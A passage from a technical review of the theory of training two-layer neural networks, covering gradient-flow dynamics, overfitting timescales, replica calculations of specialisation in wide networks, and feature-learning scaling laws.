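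The replacement removes rare, very large outputs. This would matter for a single squared unit, because such outputs trap the student in phase retrieval, but it matters less when many different units contribute to the output. Montanari and Urbani compared the theory with SGD on ordinary two-layer networks, including runs with d = 200 and ρ = 0.3, and found that it described the training curves well. The theory assumes gradient flow, so these runs tested both the replacement and the use of gradient flow to approximate SGD.

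### Learning the feature: times of order 1

The example below uses φ = g, h(q) = 0.9q + q³/6, and σ = 0.3. A student that always outputs zero has a test error of 0.578, and the best possible error is 0.045.

For large m and times of order 1, the memory terms drop out and two ordinary differential equations remain:

dR/dt = ρa(1 − R²)[h′(R) − aR·h′(R²)],

da/dt = ρ[h(R) − a·h(R²)].

In each bracket, the first term comes from the target and the second from the hidden units' combined output. The overlap grows immediately from R = 0, so there is no plateau. Integrating from a = 1 gives an error of about 0.06 at t ≈ 7, when R is only about 0.75. The remaining alignment is slow, with 1 − R shrinking roughly as 3/t. The value of a rises temporarily before returning to 1.

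The training error follows the same curve because the student can't yet fit the noise. Each hidden unit has d weights and there are n labels, so a unit's correlation with the label noise is at most of order √(d/n) = 1/√(ρm). The network averages over the units and multiplies by a, so its output's correlation with the noise is at most of order a/√(ρm). The output weights must therefore grow to order √m for the student to fit the noise.

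### Slow growth: up to times of order m

How fast do they grow? Labels that are pure noise (φ = 0) give the clearest answer. Each hidden unit then moves downhill on a random function on the sphere, and its equations are those of a well-studied spin glass, the spherical p-spin model. It reaches a correlation of κσ/√(ρm) with the noise, where κ is 2/3 for the cubic part of h. (The units jointly cancel the linear part of their output.) An output weight grows at ρ times this correlation, so

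a ≈ κσ√ρ·t/√m,

which reaches order √m when t is of order m. Until then, the training error stays near σ²/2 even though the hidden weights have moved a long way.

For the case with a target, Montanari and Urbani calculated the first correction to the two equations above. At long times, it adds an amount proportional to t/m to the output weights, so the equations should fail when t is of order m. This estimate extrapolates from an expansion they derived for times of order 1. The correction is only of order 1 when t is of order m, and the further growth to order √m comes from numerical solutions of the DMFT equations. In these solutions, overfitting starts at a time proportional to m, but they don't cover enough values of m to show how long the transition takes.

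In this intermediate period, the training error falls slowly. The test error stays roughly constant, though it can rise or fall slightly, and the gap between the two errors vanishes for large m.

### Overfitting and loss of the feature

Once a = γ√m with γ of order 1, the student fits the noise and the training error goes to zero. At the same time R falls to order 1/√m, with aR close to 1. The linear part of the output is proportional to aR, so the student keeps the linear part of the target and loses the rest. In the example, the test error is then approximately

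½[σ² + 1/6 + γ²/6].

The first 1/6 is the variance of the target's nonlinear part. The term γ²/6 is the variance of the student's nonlinear output, which fits noise on the training set and is useless on new inputs. The test error therefore ends above 0.128, almost three times the best possible error. A student trained to the end does worse than ordinary linear regression on the same data, because 0.128 is the error of the best linear predictor and n is much larger than d.

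| | t of order 1 | Between 1 and m | t of order m and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | falls towards σ²/2 | falls slowly | falls to zero |
| Test error | same as training error | roughly constant | rises well above σ²/2 |
| Output weights | order 1 | between order 1 and √m | order √m |
| Overlap R with u | rises towards 1 | starts to decrease | falls to order 1/√m |

The output weights change slowly enough for the rest of the network to adjust to them. At each moment the training error is close to the value it would reach if the output weights were frozen at their current size. The output weights stop growing near the smallest γ at which gradient flow can fit all the labels. Montanari and Urbani observed both relations numerically and left open whether they are exact.

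The linear network of the earlier sections also had a best time to stop, but it was still learning when it began to fit the noise. Here training can stop at any time well above 1 and well below m, and this window gets longer as m grows. Because ρ is fixed, the number of examples also grows with m, so this doesn't mean that enlarging a network on a given data set delays overfitting.

A separate calculation instead fixes n/d, uses pure-noise labels of variance 1 and a different h, and freezes the output weights at 1. Gradient flow fits the noise only if n/d is below a threshold that tends to about 1.18 as m grows. Above that limit, even an infinitely wide network can't fit the labels, so the size of the output weights matters more here than the number of weights.

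### Starting with large output weights

The student can also start with a = γ₀√m, called lazy initialisation. The output is then so sensitive to the hidden weights that the student can learn the linear part of the target by changing them only slightly, in a time of order 1/m. At times of order 1, the hidden weights move far, but at right angles to u. The training error falls during this stage, while the test error does not change.

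If γ₀ is above the interpolation threshold, the training error reaches zero in this period and training effectively ends. If γ₀ is below the threshold, the output weights grow at times of order m until they reach it, and the test error rises. The student does not learn the nonlinear part of the target in either case. For γ₀ = 1 in the example, the formula above gives a test error of 0.21 once the student has learned the linear part, compared with 0.045 for a student that starts with small output weights and stops training before it overfits.

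These values are for infinite width. When h has a quadratic part, lazy students of finite width did somewhat better than the limit in the numerical solutions, so widening such a network can make it perform worse. The difference shrank roughly as 1/√m. Montanari and Urbani suggest that an overlap of order 1/√m lets these students learn a little of the target's quadratic part.

### What they prove

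Most of these results come from guessing how each quantity scales with m, checking the guess against the DMFT equations, and comparing it with numerical solutions. Two results are theorems about the original network, without the Gaussian replacement.

For a bounded and smooth activation function, one theorem bounds the gap between test and training error by a constant times (a₀ + a₁t)²/√m, where a₀ is the initial output weight and a₁ does not depend on m. An output weight changes at a rate of at most ρ times the root-mean-square residual times the root-mean-square activation of its unit. Gradient flow never increases the residual, so output weights grow at most linearly in time. The gap is therefore small as long as t is much less than m^(1/4). The other theorem shows that the network follows the two feature-learning equations up to a time of order (log m)^(1/3).

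Together these results establish that learning precedes overfitting in wide networks, but not that overfitting is delayed until t is of order m, or that the student then loses the feature. With 10,000 hidden units, m^(1/4) is only 10.

### What an equilibrium average can still say

At zero temperature, the Gibbs distribution includes only students that fit every label, so it excludes the good student that gradient flow finds before time m. Raising the temperature until the typical training error is σ²/2 does not recover that student either, because whether a typical student is aligned with u then depends on how many aligned and unaligned students there are. Gradient flow reaches the aligned students because it learns the feature before it can fit noise.

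The output weights also complicate an equilibrium calculation. With more weights than examples, the training loss does not confine the output weights, so the calculation has to impose a penalty or fix γ, whereas under gradient flow, training determines γ.

For a fixed γ, however, an equilibrium calculation can determine whether any student fits the labels. Take pure noise and the cubic part of h. A student that fits the noise exactly has a covariance of σ² with it, and the largest possible covariance is γσκ/√ρ, where κ now stands for the best value on the whole sphere. Hence

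γ ≥ σ√ρ/κ.

The best κ follows from the lowest energy of the spherical spin glass, which physicists have long known from replicas. For the cubic case it is about 0.677, so at ρ = 0.3 no student with γ below about 0.81σ can fit the noise. (This neglects the linear part of the output, which can fit only a fraction d/n of the noise.)

The gradient-flow threshold can be higher than the existence threshold, but not lower. Even a single unit descending from a random start stops at κ = 0.667, slightly short of the best value. Montanari and Urbani therefore locate the gradient-flow threshold from the dynamics. They solve the DMFT equations at fixed γ, record how long the training error takes to fall below 10⁻⁷σ², and find the ρ at which this time diverges. The time grows as the inverse square of the distance to the threshold.

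### Mini-batch noise

The 2020 theory of Mignacco and co-workers covers batches that contain a fixed fraction of the training set. Such batches are unrealistic for large data sets, because practical training uses a few examples per step. Two papers from 2026 treat smaller batches.

The linear network shows where the noise enters. Under gradient flow, a training example acted on the weights continuously. With small batches it acts only when it is drawn. In terms of the response function R, its residual becomes

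r₀(t) = g(t) − σζ₀ − ∫ R(t, t′) r₀(t′) dz(t′).

The process z jumps by the learning rate per example each time the example is drawn, and time is scaled so that z rises at an average rate of 1. Fan and Wang (2026) proved in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Multi-Index Models* that z is a Poisson process in the limit, for any batch size that grows more slowly than n. With one random example per step, each example is drawn once every n steps on average. But 37% of the examples aren't drawn at all in a given n steps, and this randomness does not average out as n grows.

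In the limit, the equations depend on the learning rate and batch size only through their ratio. If this ratio goes to zero, the jumps become small and frequent, and the equations reduce to gradient flow. If n/d goes to infinity, the equations reduce to the one-pass equations.

In *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory*, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026) replaced the jumps with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. This turns SGD into a stochastic differential equation, for which they proved the DMFT equations. For linear regression, the replacement does not change the training and test errors, because they depend only on the mean and variance of z. For nonlinear networks, the theories with jumps and with Gaussian noise differ unless the learning rate is small compared with the batch size. In simulations by Fan and Wang, SGD sometimes reached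 minima that generalised differently from those reached by either gradient flow or the Gaussian approximation, and DMFT predicted the differences.

### Solving the equations numerically

On a uniform grid with N time steps, each correlation or response function has about N²/2 entries, and each entry requires an integral over the past, so memory grows as N² and computing time as N³. With a step of 0.1, reaching t = 1,000 takes 10,000 steps, 50 million entries per function and around 10¹² operations. Overfitting starts at a time proportional to m, so doubling m multiplies the work needed to reach it by eight. This is one reason the scaling of the overfitting period is hard to determine.

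Most points on that grid are unnecessary, because the functions change quickly only when the two times are close together or when the earlier one is near the start of training. *DYNAMITE*, a solver by Lang, Citro and colleagues (2026), uses a fixed set of ratios t′/t, dense near 0 and 1, and interpolates between them. It adapts its time step and regularly deletes stored time slices whose removal barely changes the integrals. Computing time then grows linearly with the simulated time, and memory grows roughly as the cube root of the simulated time. Lang and colleagues reached times of 10⁷, compared with about 10³ for uniform grids.

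The solver was tested on spherical spin glasses, not on learning problems. For gradient descent from a random start, though, the spin-glass equations are the same as those Montanari and Urbani derived for a hidden unit trained on pure noise, so the solver could directly calculate how fast the output weights grow. That would be useful for activation functions whose h has both a quadratic and a cubic part, because these correspond to mixed spin glasses, for which nobody has a formula for κ. The classical long-time solution assumes that the system eventually loses memory of every state it has passed through, and numerical solutions indicate that mixed models never do. The full equations for a two-layer network contain more functions, and nobody has yet published a test of the solver on those equations.

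The equations for small batches take less computation to simulate than those for gradient flow. An example acts on the weights only when it is drawn, so its memory integral becomes a sum over a few jumps per pass through the data.

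## Two-layer networks as wide as their input

The theory in the previous section takes d to infinity first and then makes the network wide. If the number of hidden units k instead grows in proportion to d, overlaps no longer simplify the problem. For example, if a student and a teacher each have 200 hidden units and 50 inputs, training can change 60,100 overlaps but only 10,000 student weights.

Both classical methods fail when the hidden layer is as wide as the input. The replica method evaluates an integral over overlaps at the point where the integrand is largest, which requires the number of overlaps to stay fixed as d grows. The one-pass equations require each overlap to be self-averaging, but the overlap between a student unit and a teacher unit that have not aligned is of order 1/√d, no larger than its random fluctuations. Recent work repairs both methods by tracking a few averages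 over all the overlaps.

### Moments of the overlaps

Suppose the teacher produces the labels

y = (1/√k) Σ g(u_j·x/√d) + σζ,

and the student has the same form, with weight vectors w_i. All output weights are equal here. Write R_ij for the overlap w_i·u_j/d and define the moments

R_p = (1/k) Σ (R_ij)^p,

where the sum runs over all pairs of a student and a teacher unit. Q_p and T_p are the same moments for pairs within the student and within the teacher. With the Hermite expansion of g from the section on phase retrieval, the average squared difference between the student's output and the teacher's noiseless output becomes

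ε = Σ ν_p (T_p − 2R_p + Q_p), with ν_p = p! c_p².

ν_p is the variance that degree p contributes to the output of a single hidden unit. For ReLU, the linear part accounts for 73% of the output's variance, the quadratic part for 23%, and all higher degrees together for about 3%.

Unlike the first two moments, those with p ≥ 3 can be non-zero only if some student units specialise, meaning that they have an overlap of order 1 with a teacher unit. Unaligned overlaps are of order 1/√d, and there are k² of them, so they contribute at most about k/d^(p/2) to R_p. This contribution stays constant for p = 2 but vanishes for p ≥ 3.

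Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. The linear part of the teacher depends only on the sum of its weight vectors u_j, which has d entries. The quadratic part depends on the d × d matrix S = Σ u_j u_jᵀ/√k, which has about d²/2 distinct entries, and the cubic part depends on about d³/6 numbers. With a number of examples proportional to kd, a student can learn the linear part exactly and the quadratic part at least partially, but it can learn the cubic part only by finding the individual vectors u_j.

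### The replica calculation with a matrix inside

Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, calculated the Bayes-optimal error for n of order kd and a general activation function. They assumed that, on a new input, the outputs of the teacher and of several networks drawn from the posterior are jointly Gaussian. Histograms from networks with d = 300 and k = 150 closely matched the predicted Gaussians.

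For equal output weights, two order parameters remain: R_2 and the overlap M between a student unit and its own teacher unit. For p ≥ 3, R_p equals M^p, and the Bayes-optimal error is

ε = ν_2(1 + k/d − R_2) + Σ ν_p(1 − M^p),

where the sum starts at p = 3. Whether the student knows the output weights makes no difference in the limit, because there are only k of them and n is of order kd.

The difficulty is to find the volume of weight space that corresponds to a given R_2. In ridge regression the overlaps were quadratic in the weights, so the volume followed from a Gaussian integral. R_2 compares two matrices that are each quadratic in the weights, which makes the constraint quartic. Barbier and colleagues get around this in three steps:

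1. They treat the matrix S of each copy of the student, rather than its weights, as the basic variable.
2. They replace the true distribution of these matrices at a given M by a simpler one. It uses matrices built from Gaussian weights and couples the copies just strongly enough to reproduce the correct average overlap between two of them.
3. The simpler distribution does not change when the input space is rotated, so they can integrate over eigenvalues and rotations separately. The integral over rotations is the Harish-Chandra–Itzykson–Zuber integral from random-matrix theory. It averages exp(c·Tr(OAOᵀB)) over all rotations O and depends only on the eigenvalues of A and B.

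The result contains the solution of a simpler problem, in which one observes S with added symmetric noise and has to estimate it. Let m(x) be the lowest possible mean squared error at signal-to-noise ratio x, scaled so that m(0) = 1. Without specialisation, the saddle-point equations reduce to

1 + k/d − R_2 = m(x), with x = 2ν_2 n/(d²(σ² + ε)).

The student's error ε adds to the label noise, as in the formula for the best ridge penalty. Here ε includes the teacher's higher-degree parts, which act as noise until the student specialises.

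For the perceptron, a cavity argument that adds one weight at a time gives the same answer as the replica method. In *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) do not expect such an argument to be exact for wide networks, because a single-weight description does not capture correlations between the entries of S.

### The universal phase and the jump to specialisation

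With few examples per weight, M is zero and the student learns only the linear and quadratic parts. Barbier and colleagues call this the universal phase because the error is the same whether the teacher's weights are Gaussian or ±1. If the activation function is odd, there is no quadratic part, and more examples do not lower the error until the student specialises.

An activation function with only a linear and a cubic part makes the transition easy to calculate. Let ν_3 = 1, let the weights be Gaussian, and write α for n/(kd). The matrix terms drop out, and the replica formula gives

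M/(1 − M) = 3αM²/(σ² + 1 − M³).

M = 0 is always a solution. Because the right-hand side is quadratic in M, a small alignment shrinks to zero no matter how many examples per weight there are. For σ² = 0.1, a specialised solution appears at α ≈ 1.20 and becomes the equilibrium state at α ≈ 1.28, where M jumps from 0 to 0.86 and the error falls from 1 to 0.37. As the noise goes to zero, both values of α tend to 1, the value at which Ahr and colleagues found the jump to perfect generalisation in narrower networks.

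Purely quadratic units with Gaussian weights can't specialise, because rotating the hidden units among themselves leaves S unchanged. They can specialise when the weights are ±1, because a rotation generally produces weights other than ±1. The first version of the theory, *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025), used separate formulas for the two phases and placed the transition where their free energies cross. The later version covers both phases with one formula.

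Barbier and colleagues conjecture that this formula is exact when the activation function has no quadratic part, and they have a partial proof. With a quadratic part, the formula may not be exact, because the second step above could be an approximation. For purely quadratic units, Gaussian weights and k smaller than about d, their numerical solution favours specialisation, which contradicts a rigorous result. The free energy is off by at most about 1%, and they could not tell whether the error comes from the theory or from the numerical evaluation of the matrix integral.

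### What samplers and optimisers reach

Barbier and colleagues tested the theory with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples the posterior using gradients to make long moves. In networks with d = 200 and k = 100, samplers that started at the teacher followed the specialised solution. An extended form of message passing, which Maillard and co-workers introduced for quadratic units, followed the universal solution. This algorithm runs in polynomial time, but it is designed to estimate S and can't specialise.

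When started at random, however, the sampler quickly reached the error of the universal phase and stalled there, although the specialised state was the equilibrium. These tests used tanh(2z) units, equal output weights and five examples per weight, and the time to escape grew exponentially with d. When the output weights came from a continuous distribution, the tests were inconclusive about whether specialisation is hard.

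The optimiser Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, also stalled. For ReLU units, its error settled at twice the universal Bayes-optimal error, as a single posterior draw's does. A student with five times as many hidden units as the teacher reached about 1.2 times the universal error, which is what averaging five draws gives. Barbier and colleagues conclude that Adam behaves much like a posterior sampler. This description fits the tanh networks less well, because Adam came close to the universal error there without any averaging. They suggest that this happens because tanh has no quadratic part, which leaves an unspecialised student with a noisy linear problem.

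They also replaced the Gaussian inputs with images of handwritten digits, reduced to 12 × 12 pixels and labelled by a random teacher. The errors agreed with the theory for Gaussian inputs of the same covariance, except when there were few examples.

### More than one hidden layer

With two hidden layers and an odd activation function, the theory needs three kinds of overlap, one for each layer's weight matrix and one for their product. A student can learn part of the product without learning either matrix, just as it can learn S without finding the teacher's units.

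As the number of examples increases, the first layer specialises before the second. The linear part of the second layer's activation connects each first-layer unit directly to the output, so the student can learn the first layer while the second is still unknown. The student cannot learn the second layer first, because the equations multiply the second layer's overlap by a function of the first layer's overlap, and this function is zero when the first layer has not specialised. Learning spreads gradually from the first layer to the second when the output weights are Gaussian, but when they are equal, the student learns the second layer and the product matrix together in a sudden jump.

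This order appears as the amount of data grows, but something similar happened during training. With equal output weights, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo from a random start got stuck in a state where only the first layer had specialised. The theory has a metastable solution with the same error as this state. Adam remained at the higher error of the universal phase.

For three or more hidden layers, Barbier and colleagues restrict the theory to activation functions without linear and quadratic parts. If these are scaled to unit variance and the output weights are equal, the covariance between the outputs of student and teacher is

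G(M_L G(M_(L−1) … G(M_1)…)), with G(q) = Σ ν_p q^p,

where M_l is the overlap in layer l and the sum again starts at p = 3. If any layer's overlap is zero, the whole expression is zero, so all layers specialise at the same number of examples. Beyond the transition, the overlap decreases from the first layer to the last in the networks they calculated, which had up to five hidden layers of width d.

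Deeper teachers also required more examples per layer. One reason is that a student who already knew the first layer would face the same problem as a student of a teacher with one layer fewer. Having to learn the first layer too can only make the remaining layers harder to find. Simulations with up to three hidden layers agreed with the predicted errors, but they were run only at d = 50 or 30 because larger networks were too hard to sample.

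### One-pass training before specialisation

Zhou and colleagues apply the same moments to one-pass training. Their labels are noiseless, and after each step they rescale the student's weights to keep their total squared length at kd. Each step uses one new example, so n is also the number of steps. The learning rate η multiplies the gradient of the squared error without a factor of ½.

The student learns the linear part first. On average, one example changes the first moments by

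ΔR_1 = (2ην_1/d)(T_1 − R_1),

ΔQ_1 = (4ην_1/d)(R_1 − Q_1).

The linear part of the error therefore decays as exp(−4ην_1 n/d), and the student learns it from a number of examples of order d/η.

The quadratic part takes of order d²/η examples, and its equations do not close by themselves. The change in R_2 depends on sums over triangles of overlaps, such as R_mi R_mj T_ij for one student unit m and two teacher units i and j, which are not moments. Zhou and colleagues assume that any finite set of unaligned overlaps is jointly Gaussian, as it is at a random start. Averages of products then reduce to sums of products of covariances, and the triangles become functions of the first two moments:

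ΔR_2 = (8ην_2/d²)[T_2 − Q_2 + (d/k)R_2(Q_2 − R_2)],

ΔQ_2 = (16ην_2/d²)[2(R_2 − Q_2) + (d/k)(R_2 + T_2 − 2Q_2) + (d/k)Q_2(Q_2 − R_2)].

The terms with products of moments come from rescaling the weights. In simulations with k = 400 and d = 100, the equations predicted the entire error curve for units with only a linear and a quadratic part. For ReLU, ELU (a smoother variant of ReLU) and tanh units they worked up to a plateau, where the error is

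ε = 2 Σ ν_p, summed over p ≥ 3.

That is about 0.023 for ReLU. When there are many examples, the Bayes-optimal error in the universal phase approaches half this value, because averaging over the posterior removes the student's higher-degree parts, which are unrelated to the teacher's.

The equations fail when the student specialises, because about k of the k² overlaps then separate from the Gaussian bulk and dominate all the moments with p ≥ 3. Zhou and colleagues found closed equations in five quantities for a student that starts partly aligned with the teacher. There is still no closed description of how a student that starts at random becomes aligned.

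### How many examples specialisation takes

The time of the transition can still be estimated. Let r be the lowest degree above two in the Hermite expansion of g, which is 3 for tanh and ELU and 4 for ReLU. On the plateau, the linear and quadratic parts no longer exert an average force. The overlap ω between one student unit and one teacher unit then changes per example by about

Δω = (2ην_r/(kd)) [rω^(r−1) − ηaL·ω],

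where a is the average of g′(z)² for a standard Gaussian z, and L = T_r − 2R_r + Q_r, which is about 2 on the plateau. The first term aligns the two units, and the second is the shrinking due to rescaling, as in one-pass phase retrieval.

Each student unit can align with any of k teacher units, so its largest initial overlap matters. For Gaussian overlaps this is about √(2R_2 ln k/k). At k = d = 560 it is about 0.21, compared with 0.06 for a typical overlap. If the second term is negligible, integrating the first from this starting value gives

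n of order k^(1+r/2)/(η(log k)^((r−2)/2)).

The learning rate must be small enough for the first term to exceed the second at the start, so η can be at most of order (log k/k)^((r−2)/2). At that rate, specialisation takes

n of order k^r/(log k)^(r−2).

A single student unit learning from a single teacher unit would need about d^(r−1) examples. The additional factor of k arises because each unit contributes only a small share of the output. In narrow networks, the plateau lengthens only with the logarithm of d because all units share a finite overlap. In wide networks, this shared overlap is of order 1/k, which is too small to have the same effect.

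The estimate assumes that the other hidden units do not cancel the growth of ω on average. Zhou and colleagues checked this assumption numerically. They also measured the onset of specialisation for r from 3 to 6 at η = 0.1, with k = d up to 560, and found that the onset followed the formula for a fixed learning rate.

### How the quadratic part shields the student

Zhou and colleagues explain this agreement by the effect of having learned the quadratic part. A student that has learned both the linear and the quadratic part satisfies

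Σ w_i = Σ u_i and WᵀW = UᵀU,

where the rows of W and U are the weight vectors of student and teacher. Its weights are then a rotated version of the teacher's, with the hidden units mixed among themselves. Specialisation means finding the right rotation.

Each new example pushes the weights in a random direction, mostly one that violates these two conditions. The linear and quadratic parts of the error soon push them back. Only the noise along the allowed rotations accumulates, and its variance is proportional to ν_r² instead of ν_r. This raises the largest usable learning rate by a factor of order a/ν_r, about 75 for ReLU, and reduces the number of examples needed by the same factor, without changing the power of k.

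The calculation assumes that the weights stay exactly on the set defined by the two conditions, which SGD does not guarantee. To test the calculation, Zhou and colleagues trained 16 students from the same point on the plateau with different inputs and measured how fast their overlaps spread apart. As predicted, the spread grew in proportion to ν_r over short periods and in proportion to ν_r² over periods longer than the quadratic relaxation time. This result is better evidence than the timing measurements. For r = 3 and k = 560, the constants in their formula give a largest usable learning rate of about 0.16 even without shielding, so the runs at 0.1 did not need shielding.

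ReLU networks may never reach zero error, even after specialising. Apart from its linear term, the ReLU's expansion contains only even degrees, so a student unit can align with either u_j or −u_j. If the output weights are fixed, units that align with the wrong sign remain that way.

### The same teacher, with and without reuse

For r = 3, the equilibrium student specialises with a number of examples of order k², while one-pass training at the largest usable learning rate needs of order k³/log k. Increasing both k and d from 100 to 1,000 thus multiplies the first number by 100 and the second by about 670. The two set-ups differ in more than the reuse of data:

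| | Equilibrium | One pass |
|---|---|---|
| Examples for r = 3 | order k² | order k³/log k |
| Label noise | Gaussian, variance σ² | none |
| Learning rate | none | falls as √(log k/k) |
| Student | Bayes-optimal, unlimited computation | one SGD step per example |

At a fixed learning rate, the one-pass estimate is k^(5/2)/√(log k), and the same increase in k multiplies it by about 260. The estimate can't hold for arbitrarily large k, because the shrinking term eventually dominates at any fixed rate.

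Label noise probably does not explain the gap. It would add σ² to the squared residual in the shrinking term, which would lower the usable learning rate by a constant factor but not change the power of k.

Computation matters more, because with equal output weights the samplers and optimisers that had only order k² examples took exponentially long to specialise, whereas one-pass training specialises in polynomial time. It is unknown whether an efficient algorithm that reuses its examples could specialise with fewer than k³/log k of them. Two steps on the same batch removed the obstacle for a single cubic unit, so Zhou and colleagues expect their estimate to depend on using fresh examples, but nobody has yet extended the calculation for wide networks to reused data.

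## Teachers whose features differ in importance

In the wide networks of the previous section, all teacher units had the same output weight, so they became learnable at the same number of examples. Suppose instead that the output weights fall as a power law:

y = Σ v_i g(u_i·x/√d) + σζ, with v_i ∝ i^(−β) and Σ v_i² = 1.

Papers on this model call each teacher unit a feature. The student learns strong features before weak ones, each in a sudden step. Together, many steps of different sizes produce a nearly smooth power law. Researchers want to explain these power laws because the loss of large language models follows them as data, computation and model size grow.

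We take β > ½, so that a few strong features carry most of the output's variance. With β = 1 and many features, the strongest carries 61% of that variance. Power laws can also come from the input spectrum. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* uses DMFT to relate the exponent of that spectrum to the regularisation and the best stopping time. Here the inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in all directions.

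### Which features the data determine

*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (Nguyen and Barbier, 2026) calculates the Bayes-optimal error for k proportional to d and n much larger than d, assuming noisy labels and an activation function without a quadratic part. As before, the linear part is easy to learn, so we can leave it out.

They used the cavity method instead of replicas. Single out feature i. The student can predict part of what the other features contribute to a label, and it subtracts that part. The rest has a variance close to the excess error ε, and if it is Gaussian, it acts as additional label noise. This leaves a teacher with one unit, whose signal-to-noise ratio is

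λ_i = (n/d) v_i²/(σ² + ε).

The overlap q_i between student unit i and teacher unit i is the value of q that maximises

λ_i G(q) + q + ln(1 − q), with G(q) = Σ ν_p q^p,

where the sum starts at p = 3. The first term is the gain from fitting the data and the others are the entropy cost of alignment. The equations close with

ε = Σ v_i² [G(1) − G(q_i)].

For equal output weights, they reduce to the specialisation equation of the previous section.

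Here too, q = 0 is always a local maximum, and a large overlap gives a higher maximum only when λ_i exceeds a threshold λ_c that depends on the activation function. For purely cubic units with ν_3 = 1, the overlap jumps from 0 to 0.645 at λ_c ≈ 1.46.

The derivation is heuristic. It assumes that the leftover noise is Gaussian and that student units barely overlap with teacher units other than their own. Nguyen and Barbier proved the second assumption only for equal output weights.

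### Two power laws

Well above the threshold, 1 − q_i is about 1/(λ_i G′(1)), and feature i adds

v_i² G′(1)(1 − q_i) ≈ (σ² + ε)d/n

to the error. The output weight has cancelled. Every well-learned feature adds the same amount, which is what least squares would add for d weights when examples are plentiful. A feature below the threshold adds v_i² G(1). With k_c learnable features, the error is therefore of order

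k_c d/n + Σ v_i², summed over i > k_c.

The threshold determines k_c. The signal v_i² falls as i^(−2β) and has to exceed a level of order d/n, so k_c is of order (n/d)^(1/(2β)). The sum over the remaining features is of order k_c^(1−2β). Both parts of the error then scale as

ε ∝ n^(1/(2β) − 1).

This regime lasts until n is of order k^(2β)d, when the weakest feature becomes learnable. After that, k_c stays at k and more data only improve the student's estimates of features it has already learned, so ε ∝ n^(−1). In both regimes the error is of order k_c d/n.

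For β = 1 the exponents are −½ and −1. Quadrupling the number of examples therefore doubles the number of learnable features and halves the error. Once all features are learnable, quadrupling the number of examples cuts the error to a quarter. The table gives values calculated from the equations for 100 cubic features with β = 1 and σ² = 1. Each of the first five rows gives the point at which the last of its listed features becomes learnable.

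| Learnable features | n/(kd) | Excess error | Share from features not yet learnable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.190 | 55% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.095 | 55% |
| 20 | 10 | 0.045 | 53% |
| 50 | 60 | 0.0145 | 42% |
| 100 | 239 | 0.0042 | 0 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0 |

### Simulations with 100 features

Nguyen and Barbier compared the theory with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at d = 200 and k = 100, using tanh(2z) units. The measured overlaps agreed with the predictions for several kinds of output weights, including power laws with β = 0.3 and β = 0.7. But each run started with the first k_c student units equal to the teacher's and the others random, so the agreement supports the predicted overlaps for the learnable features given k_c, but doesn't test k_c itself. The sampled learning curve is also for β = 0.3, where the slower power law doesn't apply, because below β = ½ the many weak features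 together account for most of the variance and the error stays of order 1 until n is of order kd.

Students trained with Adam provide some evidence on k_c, because they had no such head start. With β = 1 and σ² = 0.01, a student with 100 hidden units did worse than a narrower one at n/(kd) = 2, because its extra units fitted noise. When the width was set to the theoretical k_c or to the best value from a grid search, the error followed the exponents −½ and −1. The results were similar for β = 1.2, where the predicted exponents are −7/12 and −1. When the student's width k_s was below k_c, its error fell as k_s^(1−2β), which is the total contribution of the features it had no units for. With the most data, students trained with Adam still missed about 5% of the features, all of them weak, and the error fell more slowly than 1/n.

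To explain the matching exponents, Nguyen and Barbier conjecture that Adam's threshold is higher than λ_c by a constant factor. This may be too optimistic, because the factor could grow with d. They note that for cubic units and strong noise, learning one feature is equivalent to tensor PCA, the problem of finding a hidden direction in a noisy three-way array. The known efficient algorithms for tensor PCA need a signal-to-noise ratio that grows as √d. At fixed d, a higher threshold would change only the constant in front of the power law, so experiments at d = 200 can't show whether the factor depends on d.

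With a second hidden layer, the output weights no longer set the exponent. Nguyen and Barbier find that the student learns nothing until n is of order k_1d, where k_1 is the width of the first layer. The error then falls as k_1d/n for any output weights, because every second-layer feature depends on the whole first layer, whose units all matter equally. A deep target can still produce other power laws if its features differ in importance at the level where the student must find them. *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a hierarchical target and a layer-by-layer spectral algorithm.

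### Escape times in one-pass training

*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies one-pass SGD with a power-law teacher. The labels are noiseless, and the activation function is even with an information exponent r of at least 4. The teacher's weight vectors are orthogonal, and their number grows at most as a small power of d. Each student unit's output weight equals the squared length of its weight vector, so both layers train together. Training starts from extremely small weights.

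Take units proportional to He₄, for which r = 4, and let s be the squared cosine between a student unit and teacher unit i. While s is small, it grows on average as

ds/dt = 8ηv_i s²,

where t counts training steps. The solution is

s(t) = 1/(1/s(0) − 8ηv_i t),

which becomes large near the time 1/(8ηv_i s(0)). Since s(0) is about 1/d, this is of order d/(ηv_i). After 99% of that time, s is only 100 times its initial value, or about 0.01 if d = 10,000. The error hardly moves for most of the wait and then drops suddenly. For general r, the student learns feature i at a time of order

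d^(r/2−1) i^β/η,

up to logarithms.

Small initial weights keep the features from interfering with each other. A student unit's weight vector stays short until it aligns with a teacher unit's, so until then it barely affects the output or the other student units. It then grows quickly until the student unit reproduces the teacher unit's feature. This removes that feature from the fitting error, so the remaining student units can learn the others.

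By time t, the student has learned the features up to an i proportional to t^(1/β). Summing v_i² over the rest gives

ε ∝ t^(−(2β−1)/β),

until the student runs out of hidden units. With m units it can learn about m features, which leaves an error of order m^(1−2β), the same dependence on width as for the Adam students.

Ren and colleagues tested the time law with He₄ units, d = 2,048, 1,024 teacher units and β = 0.8. With the best width for each amount of computation (width times steps), the predicted error falls as computation to the power −1/3. The measured slope was slightly steeper, which they attribute to the finite number of teacher units. They ran gradient descent on the population loss, so the test does not measure how many examples SGD needs.

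### Do the exponents agree?

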